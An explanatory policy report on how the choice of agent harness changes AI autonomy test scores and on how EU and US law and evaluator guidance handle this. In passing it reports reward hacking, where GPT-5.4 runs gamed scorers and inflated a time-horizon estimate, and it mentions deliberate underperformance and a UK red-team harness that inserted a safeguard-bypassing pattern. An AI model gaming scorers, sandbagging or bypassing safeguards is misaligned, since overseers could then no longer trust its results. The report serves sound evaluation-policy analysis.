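# Choosing the agent harness for legal tests of AI autonomy: strongest known elicitation, a regulator's fixed harness, or the developer's own product

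## Autonomy tests, agent harnesses and the three rules

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model, a program that generates text, chooses actions such as running commands, editing files or searching the web, and uses the results to choose its next step. Ordinary software around the model gives it the task, carries out the actions it requests and ends the work. Engineers call this software the harness (many papers say "scaffold"). The same model can finish a task in one harness and fail it in another.

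That is a problem for any law that treats AI tools more leniently than AI systems that act on their own. *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes such rules. It would sort systems into tiers by how many of three properties they have to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system strong in one would need a safety audit before deployment, and a system strong in all three would need government approval before training. The institute defines a strongly autonomous system as one "able to perform" many-step tasks or take complex real-world actions without significant human oversight. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026 also defines the systems it would ban by their abilities, as Cappelletti reported in *Sen.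 Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

The top tier of the Future of Life Institute's scheme depends on whether training used more than 10^27 operations, which a regulator could work out from a firm's records. But nobody can tell whether a system is "able to perform many-step tasks" from records, or from the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Someone has to give the system tasks and count how many it finishes. That ability also has to be judged in a particular harness, and the institute's definition doesn't specify one.

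A legislature could instead define autonomy by the role left to the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* distinguishes five such roles (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer) and proposes autonomy certificates as one application. Much of such a certificate would describe the harness, because the harness determines when the agent pauses for approval. A law that restricts models based on their capabilities is harder to implement, because it needs a score for the model alone and every test score reflects both the model and the harness.

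### What a test consists of

A legal test of autonomy needs multi-step tasks, a scorer, a budget and an autonomy threshold. The scorer is the procedure, usually a program, that decides whether an attempt succeeded. The budget is the number of tokens (the word fragments models process), time, money or attempts allowed for a task. If a model scores at or above the autonomy threshold, the law treats it as autonomous and restricts it.

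Researchers already run tests that lack only a legal threshold. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes one of the best known. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most of them it has paid skilled professionals to do the same work while being timed. The agent gets six independent runs at each task, within a limit on tokens and time. METR then fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from the time a human expert needs, and reports the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, called the 50% time horizon. METR warns that a two-hour horizon does not mean the agent can act alone for two hours; the figure measures how hard the tasks are. That warning matters for any statute that would use a time horizon to measure autonomy. The percentage of tasks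 completed is easier to follow and is enough for comparing legal rules.

Scoring can also go wrong, because an agent sometimes earns credit through a shortcut, such as a flaw in the checking program, without doing the work. Evaluators call this reward hacking. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's horizon at roughly 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers threw out the runs with reward hacking, according to *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a guide for outside testers by OpenAI, the model's developer. A statute that fixed the harness but left the scoring rules loose could therefore still produce a figure about twice as high as it should be.

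### One run, step by step

*Inspect* is the UK AI Security Institute's free software framework for tests of this sort. Its tutorial includes a typical agent task, a capture-the-flag exercise in which the agent must find a secret string of text on a small, isolated Linux machine.

The harness first assembles a prompt containing an instruction (explore the system, find the flag, submit it), the text of the challenge, and descriptions of the available tools, here a command line and a Python interpreter. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns text. The text typically includes some reasoning and a request, in a set format, to run a command, such as one that lists the files in a folder. This text has no effect on the Linux machine until the harness picks out the request and runs the command there. The harness then adds the request and the output to the record of the run and sends the longer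 record back to the model, which produces another request. The agent might open a file, find that it is encoded, and then write a few lines of Python to decode it. Each step takes a new call to the model.

The run can end in success when the model calls a special "submit" tool with an answer and the scorer finds the right string in it. In the tutorial's version, the model gets three attempts. If the model returns text without a tool request, the harness sends a message encouraging it to continue, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Agent Protocol* explains. The harness ends the run once the exchange reaches 30 messages. The institute's *Agent Basics* tells testers always to set a limit on messages, tokens or time, since a model can get stuck in a loop.

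Small choices like these can turn a failure into a success. Inspect allows one attempt by default, so a run with a wrong first answer scores zero, even if the model would have found the flag a minute later. OpenAI similarly says that a harness that preserves its state and retries failed actions may let a model finish a long task it never completes in a simpler harness.

### The harness, defined

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, give a definition exact enough to build a legal rule on. A harness *h* is a set of three procedures, *C*, *U* and *T*. Let *z* stand for the state of a run at some moment: the history so far, the files, any plan, the condition of the machine, the budget that remains. As long as *T*(*z*) = 0, the harness repeats this cycle:

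1. *c* = *C*(*z*). The harness builds a context *c*, the text that goes to the model, out of the state.
2. *a* ~ π(· | *c*). The model produces a response *a*. The symbol π stands for the model's probability distribution over responses, so the same context can yield a different action on another occasion. For this reason testers run each task several times.
3. (*o*, *z*′) ~ *U*(*z*, *a*). The harness carries out the action, collects the result *o*, and updates the state to *z*′.

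The run ends when *T*(*z*) is no longer 0, and the scorer then gives it a mark between 0 and 1. In the capture-the-flag exercise, *C* is the code that assembles the instruction, tool descriptions and history, *U* is the code that runs commands and records their output, and *T* is the rule about submissions and the 30 messages. An agent here is the pair (*m*, *h*) of a model and a harness.

The definition also shows why the harness has so much influence. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the model never has direct access to the state. It gets only the context, and nothing carries over from one call to the next except what the harness puts back in. If the history grows too long, the harness may drop the oldest part, including a password that the agent found on its second turn. Even a more capable model could not then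 use that password without finding it again.

A statute has to define where the harness ends, or a firm and a regulator could argue over whether a cap of 30 messages belongs to the harness or to the budget. The line has to fall somewhere near the one Wang and colleagues use when they compare harnesses. They hold fixed the tasks, the model version, the maximum context length and the time limit for a run, and they count prompts, tool formats, retries, stopping rules and limits on output length as parts of the harness.

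Harnesses range from very simple to elaborate. The standard simple one comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which prompts a model to alternate between thoughts and actions. A thought is text that joins the context and helps with later steps but changes nothing in the outside world. An action has an effect and returns an observation. In the paper's question-answering experiments, the model could only search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string on it, or finish with an answer. With one or two examples in the prompt, ReAct beat specially trained systems on a text-based household game by 34 percentage points. Its characteristic failure was that the model kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. Present-day versions have stronger tools but still repeat the same loop of acting and getting the result.

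METR says that in Triframe, a harness it developed, an advisor first proposes a strategy, several actors then generate possible actions in parallel, and several raters compare them. The harness executes only the highest-rated action. The same model fills all these roles, and *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) calls the design a single-model plan-and-vote loop. Triframe therefore makes many model calls per action where ReAct makes one, so it will usually take fewer actions on the same token budget. The extra deliberation seems to help some models but not others. METR had preliminary signs that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and OpenAI's GPT-5 with Triframe.

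Developers also build native harnesses for their own models, such as Claude Code for Claude and Codex for GPT models. Codex is close to ReAct, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code has a simple main loop that can start subagents to search code or plan. According to METR, both have much more elaborate prompts than ReAct or Triframe, and each developer has optimized its harness for its own model family.

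### Elicitation and its gap

Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do through the choice of harness, prompts, tools and budget. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and the score it would get under better elicitation. This gap can be wide. Starace found that the same model's scores differed by up to 28 percentage points across three harnesses.

For this reason, success on a test is stronger evidence about a model's ability than failure. A success without cheating shows that the model can do the task, at least sometimes, while a failure shows only that it did not do the task with that harness and budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study that used a single ReAct-style harness, treats its results as a conservative lower bound. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI, argues that a capability claim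 reported without its elicitation setup is really just a claim about a testing configuration. A regulator who restricts a model because of a high score therefore has fairly firm evidence of its ability, but one who clears a model because of a low score is relying on the tester's skill.

### Three rules for choosing the harness

The score *s*(*m*, *h*, *b*) is the percentage of the test's tasks that model *m* completes in harness *h* with budget *b*, averaged over repeated runs, and θ is the autonomy threshold. Once a legislature has chosen the tasks, scorer, *b* and θ, it still has to specify which *h* counts. It can do this in three simple ways.

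Under the strongest-elicitation rule, testers must use the best harness and methods known. If *H* is the set of harnesses known at the test date, the regulator restricts the model when the maximum of *s*(*m*, *h*, *b*) over all *h* in *H* is at least θ.

Under the reference-harness rule, the regulator issues one fixed harness *r*, tests every model in it, and restricts a model *m* when *s*(*m*, *r*, *b*) ≥ θ. Zhang and colleagues call the research version of this a locked-harness protocol. They endorse it as one valid way to compare models, but add that the resulting ranking holds only under that harness.

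Under the product-harness rule, testers use the harness *p* that the model's developer ships to users, so *p* differs from firm to firm. The regulator restricts the model when *s*(*m*, *p*, *b*) ≥ θ.

All three rules need a definite budget. The strongest-elicitation rule needs it most, because without a cap on *b*, a tester could never declare the search for the strongest score finished. The UK AI Security Institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens on a simulated network for hacking exercises. OpenAI reports that performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI's definition of maximum elicitation includes the phrase "under a defined budget".

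If the set *H* includes both the reference harness and the firm's product, the maximum score over *H* is at least as high as the score in either of them. With equal tasks, budget and threshold, the strongest-elicitation rule therefore restricts every model that either of the other rules would restrict, and possibly more, apart from chance variation between runs. Between the reference-harness rule and the product-harness rule, either can be stricter, and which one is can vary by firm.

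### Two invented firms

In an invented case, the threshold is 60%. Firm A and Firm B each have one model, and the tasks and budget are the same throughout.

| Score in % (invented) | Reference harness | Firm's own product | Best known elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A's model | 52 | 66 | 71 |
| Firm B's model | 63 | 58 | 64 |
| Models at or above 60% | B only | A only | A and B |

The regulator restricts only Firm B under the reference-harness rule, only Firm A under the product-harness rule, and both firms under the strongest-elicitation rule, even though their models are the same in all three cases.

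Scores like these could arise quite innocently. Firm A may have developed its model together with its own tools, so that the regulator's generic harness leaves it 19 points short of its best, while Firm B's model happens to suit that harness and falls only one point short. Firm B's product may score low because the firm designed it for conversation with a user, who is absent during a test. METR noticed something of the sort in real runs: GPT-5 in Codex often ended its work with a report that offered further help to a user who did not exist. (METR found no statistically significant difference between Codex and Triframe in the final result.)

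Two kinds of error are possible. In a false clearance, the regulator clears a model that can reach the threshold in a harness people could use. This happens to Firm A's model under the reference-harness rule, because it scores 52 in the regulator's harness but 66 in the product Firm A's customers use. It also happens to Firm B's model under the product-harness rule if outsiders can connect the model to other software, because it scores 63 in the reference harness. If Firm B offers the model only inside its product and can keep it there, customers cannot reach that score and the clearance is sound.

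A false restriction occurs when the regulator restricts a model that does not reach the threshold in any use the legislature meant to cover. Suppose the legislature meant to regulate products as firms sell them. Firm B's product scores 58, which is below the threshold, so restricting its model under the reference-harness rule or the strongest-elicitation rule is a false restriction. If the legislature instead meant to cover anything a capable user could build around the model, the same scores make the restriction correct.

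The two definitions can conflict. Suppose the law covers only products as sold, but people can run Firm B's model in other harnesses. Clearing the model is then a false clearance judged by what people can do with it, and restricting it is a false restriction judged by what the firm sells. No choice of harness avoids both errors, so the legislature has to decide whether to regulate what firms sell or what people can do with it.

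The rules also differ in reproducibility, fairness between firms, and how quickly their tests go out of date. Reproducibility is how likely a second laboratory would be to reach the same verdict if it tested the same model under the same rule. Fairness requires that models of equal ability get equal treatment, whoever built them and whatever harness suits them. A test goes out of date when new models and better harnesses make its scores a poor guide to what people can get a model to do.

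## What laws, bills and evaluation guidance say about the harness

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires providers of the most capable models to test them and lets the European Commission run its own tests, but it doesn't specify a harness (the software the model runs in) for testing autonomy. In the United States, a Senate bill would create a federal testing programme and leave the choice of harness to the Department of Energy. A voluntary European code and guidance for evaluators are more detailed, and mostly favour the strongest known elicitation, except where the aim is to compare models.

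### Autonomy as a criterion in the EU AI Act

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model becomes a system when someone adds components to it, such as a user interface. The European Commission explains in its FAQ on the Act that an AI agent will typically be a system with a general-purpose model inside it. In the notation used earlier, the system is the pair (*m*, *h*) and the model is *m* alone. The duties that matter here fall on the provider of *m*, although nobody can observe *m* acting as an agent without some *h*.

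Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can consider autonomy when it decides which general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Article 51, in the Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, puts a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools "including indicators and benchmarks". The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model it considers equivalent, using the criteria in Annex XIII. Point (e) of that annex, in its original wording, covers benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including "its level of autonomy and scalability, the tools it has access to". In its answers, the Commission adds that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for a designation.

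Recital 111 of the EU AI Act calls for an overall assessment of the criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk. These also include the size of the training data and the number of users, so an autonomy score alone doesn't decide the outcome. Designation doesn't ban a model, but it requires the provider to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and hacking. Wrongly designating a model would therefore harm a firm much less than wrongly restricting it under a law that kept autonomous models off the market.

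The phrase about tools is also awkward because access to tools is a property of the harness. The same model can run commands in Claude Code but only write text in a plain chat window, and the annex doesn't specify which of the two the Commission should look at. Counting only the tools in the provider's own product would follow the product-harness rule, while counting every tool a customer could connect would be much closer to the strongest-elicitation rule.

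Article 51 also directs the Commission to supplement the benchmarks as technology changes, through delegated acts, which are rules the Commission makes under powers granted by the legislature. An autonomy benchmark added this way would be a natural place to specify a fixed harness. One study for the Commission's research centre, in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes to identify high-impact capabilities from a diverse set of existing benchmarks. It uses principal components analysis, a statistical method that condenses many related scores into a few combined ones. If the set included tests of agents, each combined score would still depend partly on the harnesses used in those tests.

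### "Standardised" and "state of the art" in Article 55

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". On its own, "standardised" would favour a regulator's fixed harness, because it suggests the same procedure for every provider. "State of the art" favours the strongest-elicitation rule, because a fixed harness falls behind as methods improve.

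A standards body could satisfy both requirements in at least two ways. It could issue a fixed harness and replace it whenever a better one appeared, or it could standardise the search for the best harness by prescribing which ones to try, how much to spend on each and how to report the best result. Testing each model only in its developer's product fits the wording least well, because the harness would differ from firm to firm.

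Any such standard would still be optional. Article 55 lets providers rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard appears, meaning a European standard drawn up at the Commission's request. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. One that follows neither has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. So providers could choose not to use a harness written into a standard, whereas the reference-harness rule requires the same harness for every model.

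The difference could matter a lot if a threshold depended on the score. In the invented example, Firm A's model reached the threshold in the firm's own product but not in the reference harness, and Firm B's model did the reverse. If the reference harness were optional, Firm A would use it, and Firm B would try to persuade the Commission that testing in its own product was adequate. If Firm B succeeded, both models would fall below the threshold. An optional reference harness can therefore be more lenient than consistently applying either the reference-harness rule or the product-harness rule.

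The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this wording. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles between them. It requires the Commission to request, without undue delay, new standards for the Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but not for the testing of general-purpose models.

The larger change in 2026 was in enforcement. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to demand access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, carry out evaluations itself.

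The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for demanding access to a model. Each decision demanding access must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions. Access can include the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the infrastructure it runs on, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during a run. The Commission can ask for all the access that the provider's own employees have. With that much access, evaluators could run the model in the provider's internal harness, in a harness of their own, or both.

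The regulation's only guidance on choosing a harness is that access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". This lets the Commission fit the harness to the risk it is investigating, but a firm can't know in advance which harness it will face, and two investigations of similar models could use different ones. A firm facing a fine gets at least 21 days to respond in writing to the preliminary findings, and it can ask to see the Commission's file. If the case rested on an agent's score, the choice of harness would be an obvious thing for the firm to dispute.

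### The Code of Practice

Europe's closest thing to a rule about harnesses is in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025. Independent experts wrote the Code to help firms comply with the EU's AI Act, and the Commission describes it as voluntary. The chapter covers only models with systemic risk. One of its recitals states that risk assessment should consider the system architecture, the other software into which the model may be integrated, and the computing resources available when it runs, as far as firms can reasonably foresee them. That means assessing the harness and the computing budget along with the model.

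Appendix 3.2 turns this into a testing duty. Firms that sign the Code must use "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", with techniques that minimise the risk of under-elicitation and of the model deliberately performing badly. Examples include adapting the scaffolding, tools and computing power available during a test, and fine-tuning (training the model further). Fine-tuning changes *m* itself, so the Code covers more than the search for the best harness around a fixed model.

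The appendix then sets two minimum requirements. Testers must match the elicitation capabilities of the "misuse actors" relevant to the scenario, such as a criminal group trying to hack with the model. They must also match the context in which the firm expects people to use the model, with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". Under this second requirement, testers following the strongest-elicitation rule can go beyond the expected products to find the best score, but they can't leave those products out.

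This floor is also higher than the product-harness rule would be, because it isn't limited to what the firm itself ships. The expected context includes systems that are "planned or considered" for the model. It also includes systems that people already use with similar models, if the firm knows about them and can't exclude a similar use of its own. Suppose developers have connected a rival's model to an elaborate open-source harness, and Firm B sells access to a similar model that they could connect in the same way. Firm B would then have to test its model with equivalent software, even if its own product is a simple chat assistant. If Firm B can keep the model inside its product, the duty falls away. (There is some room for argument, because the Code joins planned uses and known uses with "and/or", and a firm might claim that looking at its own plans is enough.)

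The Code's requirement to match the skills of misuse actors is of limited help in testing autonomy. Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, is one of the systemic risks that every signatory must consider, and it seems to be the one for which autonomy tests matter most. But a loss-of-control scenario may involve no misuse actor, so testers would have no one's skills to match. The general duty of state-of-the-art elicitation would still apply, but the only concrete standard for the harness would be expected use. The Code therefore favours testing the developer's own product somewhat more for autonomy than for hacking or biological weapons.

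The Code is also unclear about whether autonomy belongs to the model or to its deployment. It gives "degree of model autonomy" as an example of the level of human oversight, in a list of risk sources that also includes access to tools and how a firm releases its model. A firm can reduce autonomy in this sense by requiring human approval before each action in its product, but this would not change the model's score in another harness.

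The Code requires evaluation teams to have "adequate" computing power, staff and engineering support, including support to find software bugs and refusals that might artificially lower a score, but it sets no definite budget. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. This is a useful measure of effort, but two competent teams could spend those days on different harnesses and get different scores. The Code also requires evaluations to be reproducible. A team can make its own runs repeatable by keeping the exact harness and settings, but it is much harder to ensure that a second team, starting from the Code alone, would get the same result.

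The Code also doesn't contain an autonomy threshold. Each firm defines its own tiers of systemic risk and describes the measures it would take at each tier. It runs the evaluations itself and must normally also bring in independent external evaluators. A legislature could copy the wording of Appendix 3.2 into a statute, but it would still have to add a threshold, a budget and a rule for cases where two evaluators disagree.

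The Code relies on a comparison between models in one place. A firm can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" if, among other conditions, it scores no higher on suitable light benchmarks than a model already accepted as safe. The firm then doesn't need external evaluators for that risk. The comparison means little unless both models run under comparable conditions, because a poor harness could make a stronger new model score no higher than the old one. The Code calls for a wide safety margin to allow for measurement error, but its test for similar models doesn't require the same harness for both.

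### The Senate's evaluation bill

In September 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S.2938). It would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing programme within 90 days for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data, model weights and the "interface engine or other implementation" of the system. Anyone who deployed such a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

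Developers would be penalised for not taking part, but a high score would not by itself keep a model off the market. The programme would collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control, give developers a report and advise Congress. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent framework, including certification procedures and licensing requirements. An autonomy threshold and a harness for testing against it would most likely come only in that framework.

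The bill's description of the tests slightly favours a reference harness. The programme is to offer "standardized and classified testing". "Standardized" suggests that all firms would be tested under the same conditions, but the bill does not define the word or say which harness testers must use. Classification would make it harder for developers to tune their models to the test, but it could also prevent them from repeating the test to check the result. Only a second laboratory with clearance could then reproduce it.

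Another clause sets a standard similar to the strongest-elicitation rule, but only for attacks on safeguards. It requires the department to use protocols that "match or exceed anticipated real-world AI jailbreaking techniques", with testers as skilled as sophisticated malicious actors. Jailbreaking means getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The clause doesn't set how hard testers must work to elicit autonomy, so a skilled jailbreaker could still run the model in a harness that drops half of the information it needs for a long task.

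The bill's definition of artificial superintelligence bears more directly on the harness. It covers AI that "exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit" three characteristics. First, the AI can enable a "device or software" to work effectively by itself for long periods, in open-ended settings and towards broad goals. Second, it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains. Third, it may be able to change its own functions in ways that could escape human control.

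Under this definition, testing only the shipped product would not be enough. If "AI" means the product, connecting the model to a better harness is a modification, and often an easy one. If it means the model, the harness is part of the "device or software" that the model enables to operate. On either reading, a model that becomes autonomous after a developer spends an afternoon connecting it to free software would meet the first characteristic. The word "easily" excludes the best harness a large team could build in a year, but the bill doesn't define the term. A workable test would need a limit, such as a maximum number of engineering hours or a restriction to publicly available software.

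For now the definition would mainly guide advice to Congress. The programme must help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence, and it must propose ways to prevent or manage that, possibly including nationalisation.

S.2938 was still awaiting consideration in the Senate Commerce Committee in March 2026. *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) reported that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a committee member, had just become a cosponsor, but warned that opposition from the AI industry might stop the bill. By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a stronger measure. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their draft would create a duty of care for AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. If the decision to block a model rested on test results, the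 harness would matter far more than it does under S.2938.

### Guidance for evaluators

Evaluators have explained more explicitly than legislators why the choice of harness depends on the question an evaluation is meant to answer. In its May 2026 guide for outside testers, OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of claim an evaluation might support and recommends a harness for each.

| Claim | Recommended harness | Nearest legal rule |
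|---|---|---|
| Capability: a system can complete tasks of a certain type | The strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget a capable user would reasonably use | Strongest-elicitation rule |
| Comparison: one system outperforms another | One shared harness, or a fixed set of standard harnesses chosen in advance | Reference-harness rule |
| Safeguards: a system's protections withstand a certain kind of attack | The setup that produces the strongest credible attack by the relevant adversary | Strongest-elicitation rule, applied to the attacker |

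A finding that a model reaches an autonomy threshold is a claim about its capability. OpenAI warns that a standardised harness can understate capability when it lacks a feature that helps the model. Its example is compaction, which preserves relevant information during a long run and improved GPT-5.5's results on hacking exercises. By this reasoning, a regulator who tested Firm A's model only in the reference harness could fairly report that it did worse there than Firm B's, but not that it was unable to reach 60%.

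Comparability also matters in law, because the same threshold applies to competing firms. A firm whose model the regulator restricts will want to know whether its rival's model went through an equally demanding test. If testers look for the best harness for each model, they may search more skilfully for one firm's model than for another's. A shared harness removes that difference, but it may suit one model better than the other. OpenAI's division doesn't resolve this conflict, because it works only if an evaluator can choose which claim to make, and a legal verdict has to support both claims.

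OpenAI recommends a fixed set of harnesses, chosen to draw reasonably strong performance from all the systems being compared, and this partly meets both needs. As an example, it cites METR's work on time horizons, which uses a small set of harnesses, including Triframe and ReAct, within each batch of results. OpenAI also suggests its own Codex as a shared harness for coding agents. Codex is open source, so anyone can inspect it, but OpenAI developed it for its own models, so a regulator would have to consider whether it disadvantages other firms' models.

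Safeguard claims matter less for an autonomy threshold, but they show why evaluators need to consider the harness from the start. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for hacking, its experts used Codex to build a custom harness. The harness inserted a pattern that bypassed the safeguards, preserved it from turn to turn and applied it to all the malicious requests that OpenAI had supplied. If the experts had used only simple prompts, their results couldn't have supported a claim about resistance to stronger attacks.

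OpenAI also wants evaluators to state when a score is only a lower bound. If performance is still rising as the budget grows, they should describe the result as performance under that harness and budget, not as the limit of what the model can do. A statute could adopt this practice with little extra work by requiring every clearance to state the harness, the budget and whether the score was still rising. People could then see how far to trust the clearance, though lawmakers would still need another basis for choosing the harness.

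The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan, published a guide to automated testing in July 2026. *Best Practice* recommends that testers always score every model's outputs the same way, but that they decide how far to standardise prompts and settings based on what they want to learn. A prompt that works badly for one model reveals little about what that model could do with a better prompt.

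The same guide asks evaluators to reflect, as far as is practical, the conditions in which people will use the model, which is the main argument for the product-harness rule. It also warns that too little elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, while too much tuning on the test's own questions produces a score the model won't match elsewhere. The network therefore tells evaluators to tune on one set of questions and report results from another. A law that adopted the strongest-elicitation rule would need that safeguard, or firms could reasonably complain that the highest-scoring harness had been fitted to the test.

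The network's guide does not cover tests of agents, although it notes that its practices apply to many of them. It refers evaluators to other documents for agent reliability, scaffolding design and the isolation of test machines, including METR's example protocol and a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST AI 800-2. A regulator could take its rules on scoring and record-keeping from the guide, but would need another source for a rule on the harness.

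## How far the harness changes scores and the ranking of firms' models

If a regulator restricts a firm's model, the firm could complain that the testing was unfair because its rival took a different test, or because the same test suited the rival's model better. The first complaint is about equal procedure, which means that every model attempts the same tasks in the same harness with the same budget. The second is about equal elicitation, which means that the elicitation gap, the difference between a model's test score and the best score it could reach, is about the same for every firm's model.

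In the invented two-firm case, the reference harness tests both models the same way, but Firm A's model scores 19 points below its best and Firm B's only 1 point below. Firm B's model therefore ranks first, although Firm A's has the higher best score. When each model is tested in its own firm's product, the procedures differ, but the gaps are nearly equal, at 5 and 6 points, and Firm A's model ranks first. This result is partly luck, because the product-harness rule doesn't require firms to build equally good products.

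The two senses wouldn't conflict if a change of harness moved every model's score by the same amount. At a fixed budget, a score would then be a simple sum:

*s*(*m*, *h*) = μ + α(*m*) + β(*h*)

Here μ is the overall average, α(*m*) is the model's contribution and β(*h*) is the harness's. If scores followed this sum exactly, the same harness would be best for every model, and any other harness would lower every model's score by the same amount. A mediocre reference harness would then be fair to every firm, and the legislature could allow for it by lowering the threshold. The conflict comes from the part of a score that this sum leaves out, which statisticians call the interaction between model and harness. So it matters both how much a harness changes scores and how much that change differs between firms' models.

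### One model in three harnesses

Starace's experiment of June 2026 is the most thoroughly documented measurement of how far the harness changes scores. Starace published the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, then ran five models on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants whose questions require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The experiment used 53 questions from GAIA's easiest level and 86 from the middle level, with three attempts at each. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished.

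One of the three harnesses was a standard ReAct loop. In another, called Planner-Actor-Rater, one role plans, a second acts, and a third reviews the answer and can send it back. In the third, planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without tools, then starts afresh with the plan and the tools. The table shows the share of correct answers at the middle level, excluding runs that a software defect cut short.

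| Correct answers, GAIA level 2 (%) | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 84 | 82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 74 | 71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 51 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69 | 75 | 86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 78 | 82 |

The largest gap is 28 points, between Opus's best and worst harness. A different firm leads in each column of the table: OpenAI in ReAct, Anthropic in Planner-Actor-Rater, and Google in planner-then-executor. With an autonomy threshold of 80%, a regulator using ReAct would restrict none of these models, one using Planner-Actor-Rater would restrict only Opus, and one using planner-then-executor would restrict all three firms' flagships.

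The defect makes these figures uncertain. During the experiment, Anthropic's service began returning an error code that Anthropic's own software library could not read. This spoiled 314 runs, all of them with Claude models in the two more structured harnesses. If those runs count as failures, the gap for Opus at level 2 is 14 points, and GPT-5.5 leads in Planner-Actor-Rater. If they are left out, the gap is 28 points. If every spoiled Opus run in Planner-Actor-Rater had succeeded, the gap would have been about 31 points, so the true figure lies between 14 and 31. The 28-point figure may be a little high, because the defect struck runs in which the harness had already trimmed old web addresses from the context, and those were probably long runs on harder questions.

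The unequal tool sets are a bigger problem for interpreting the result. The ReAct harness had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Starace therefore warns that any comparison with ReAct measures the combined effect of the tools and the control loop. Opus's scores differ by only 1 point between the two structured harnesses, which had identical tools, so most of its 28-point difference could come from the tools. But Gemini's scores differ by 11 points between those two harnesses and Haiku's by 26, so the harness can still affect a model's scores when the tools are the same.

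For legal purposes, tools are part of the harness, so a gap they cause is still a harness effect. But a regulator who wanted to shrink the gap would do better to specify good tools than to argue about planners and raters. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, which kept the comparison even, but most people would turn it on for hard tasks.

### When the ranking reverses

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) comes close to a real version of the two-firm case. The study paired five models with four general harnesses on three sets of tasks, and added Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex for comparison, making 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. The table shows the percentage of 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each solved. The last column applies an invented threshold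 of 55%.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | At or above 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1 | 49.2 | Claude only |
| openJiuwen | 41.3 | 54.0 | Neither |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9 | 52.4 | Neither |
| Pi | 30.2 | 60.3 | GPT only |
| Developer's own (Claude Code, Codex) | 49.2 | 55.6 | GPT only |
| Best of all these | 57.1 | 60.3 | Both |

A regulator who picked OpenHands as the reference harness would restrict Anthropic's model and clear OpenAI's, and one who picked Pi would do the opposite. Both harnesses are made by third parties and work with many firms' models, so neither choice would look biased in advance.

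Claude's lead in OpenHands is only five tasks, however, and Li and colleagues counted one run per task, so a second run might erase it. Its 19-task deficit in Pi is much less likely to be due to chance. It is therefore fairly certain that the harness greatly changes the gap between the two models, but less certain that Claude is really ahead in OpenHands. The other task sets give mixed support for that lead. On TUA-Bench, which covers general terminal use, Claude again led in OpenHands and trailed in the other three general harnesses. On ALE-CLI, a set of professional tasks, GPT led in all four.

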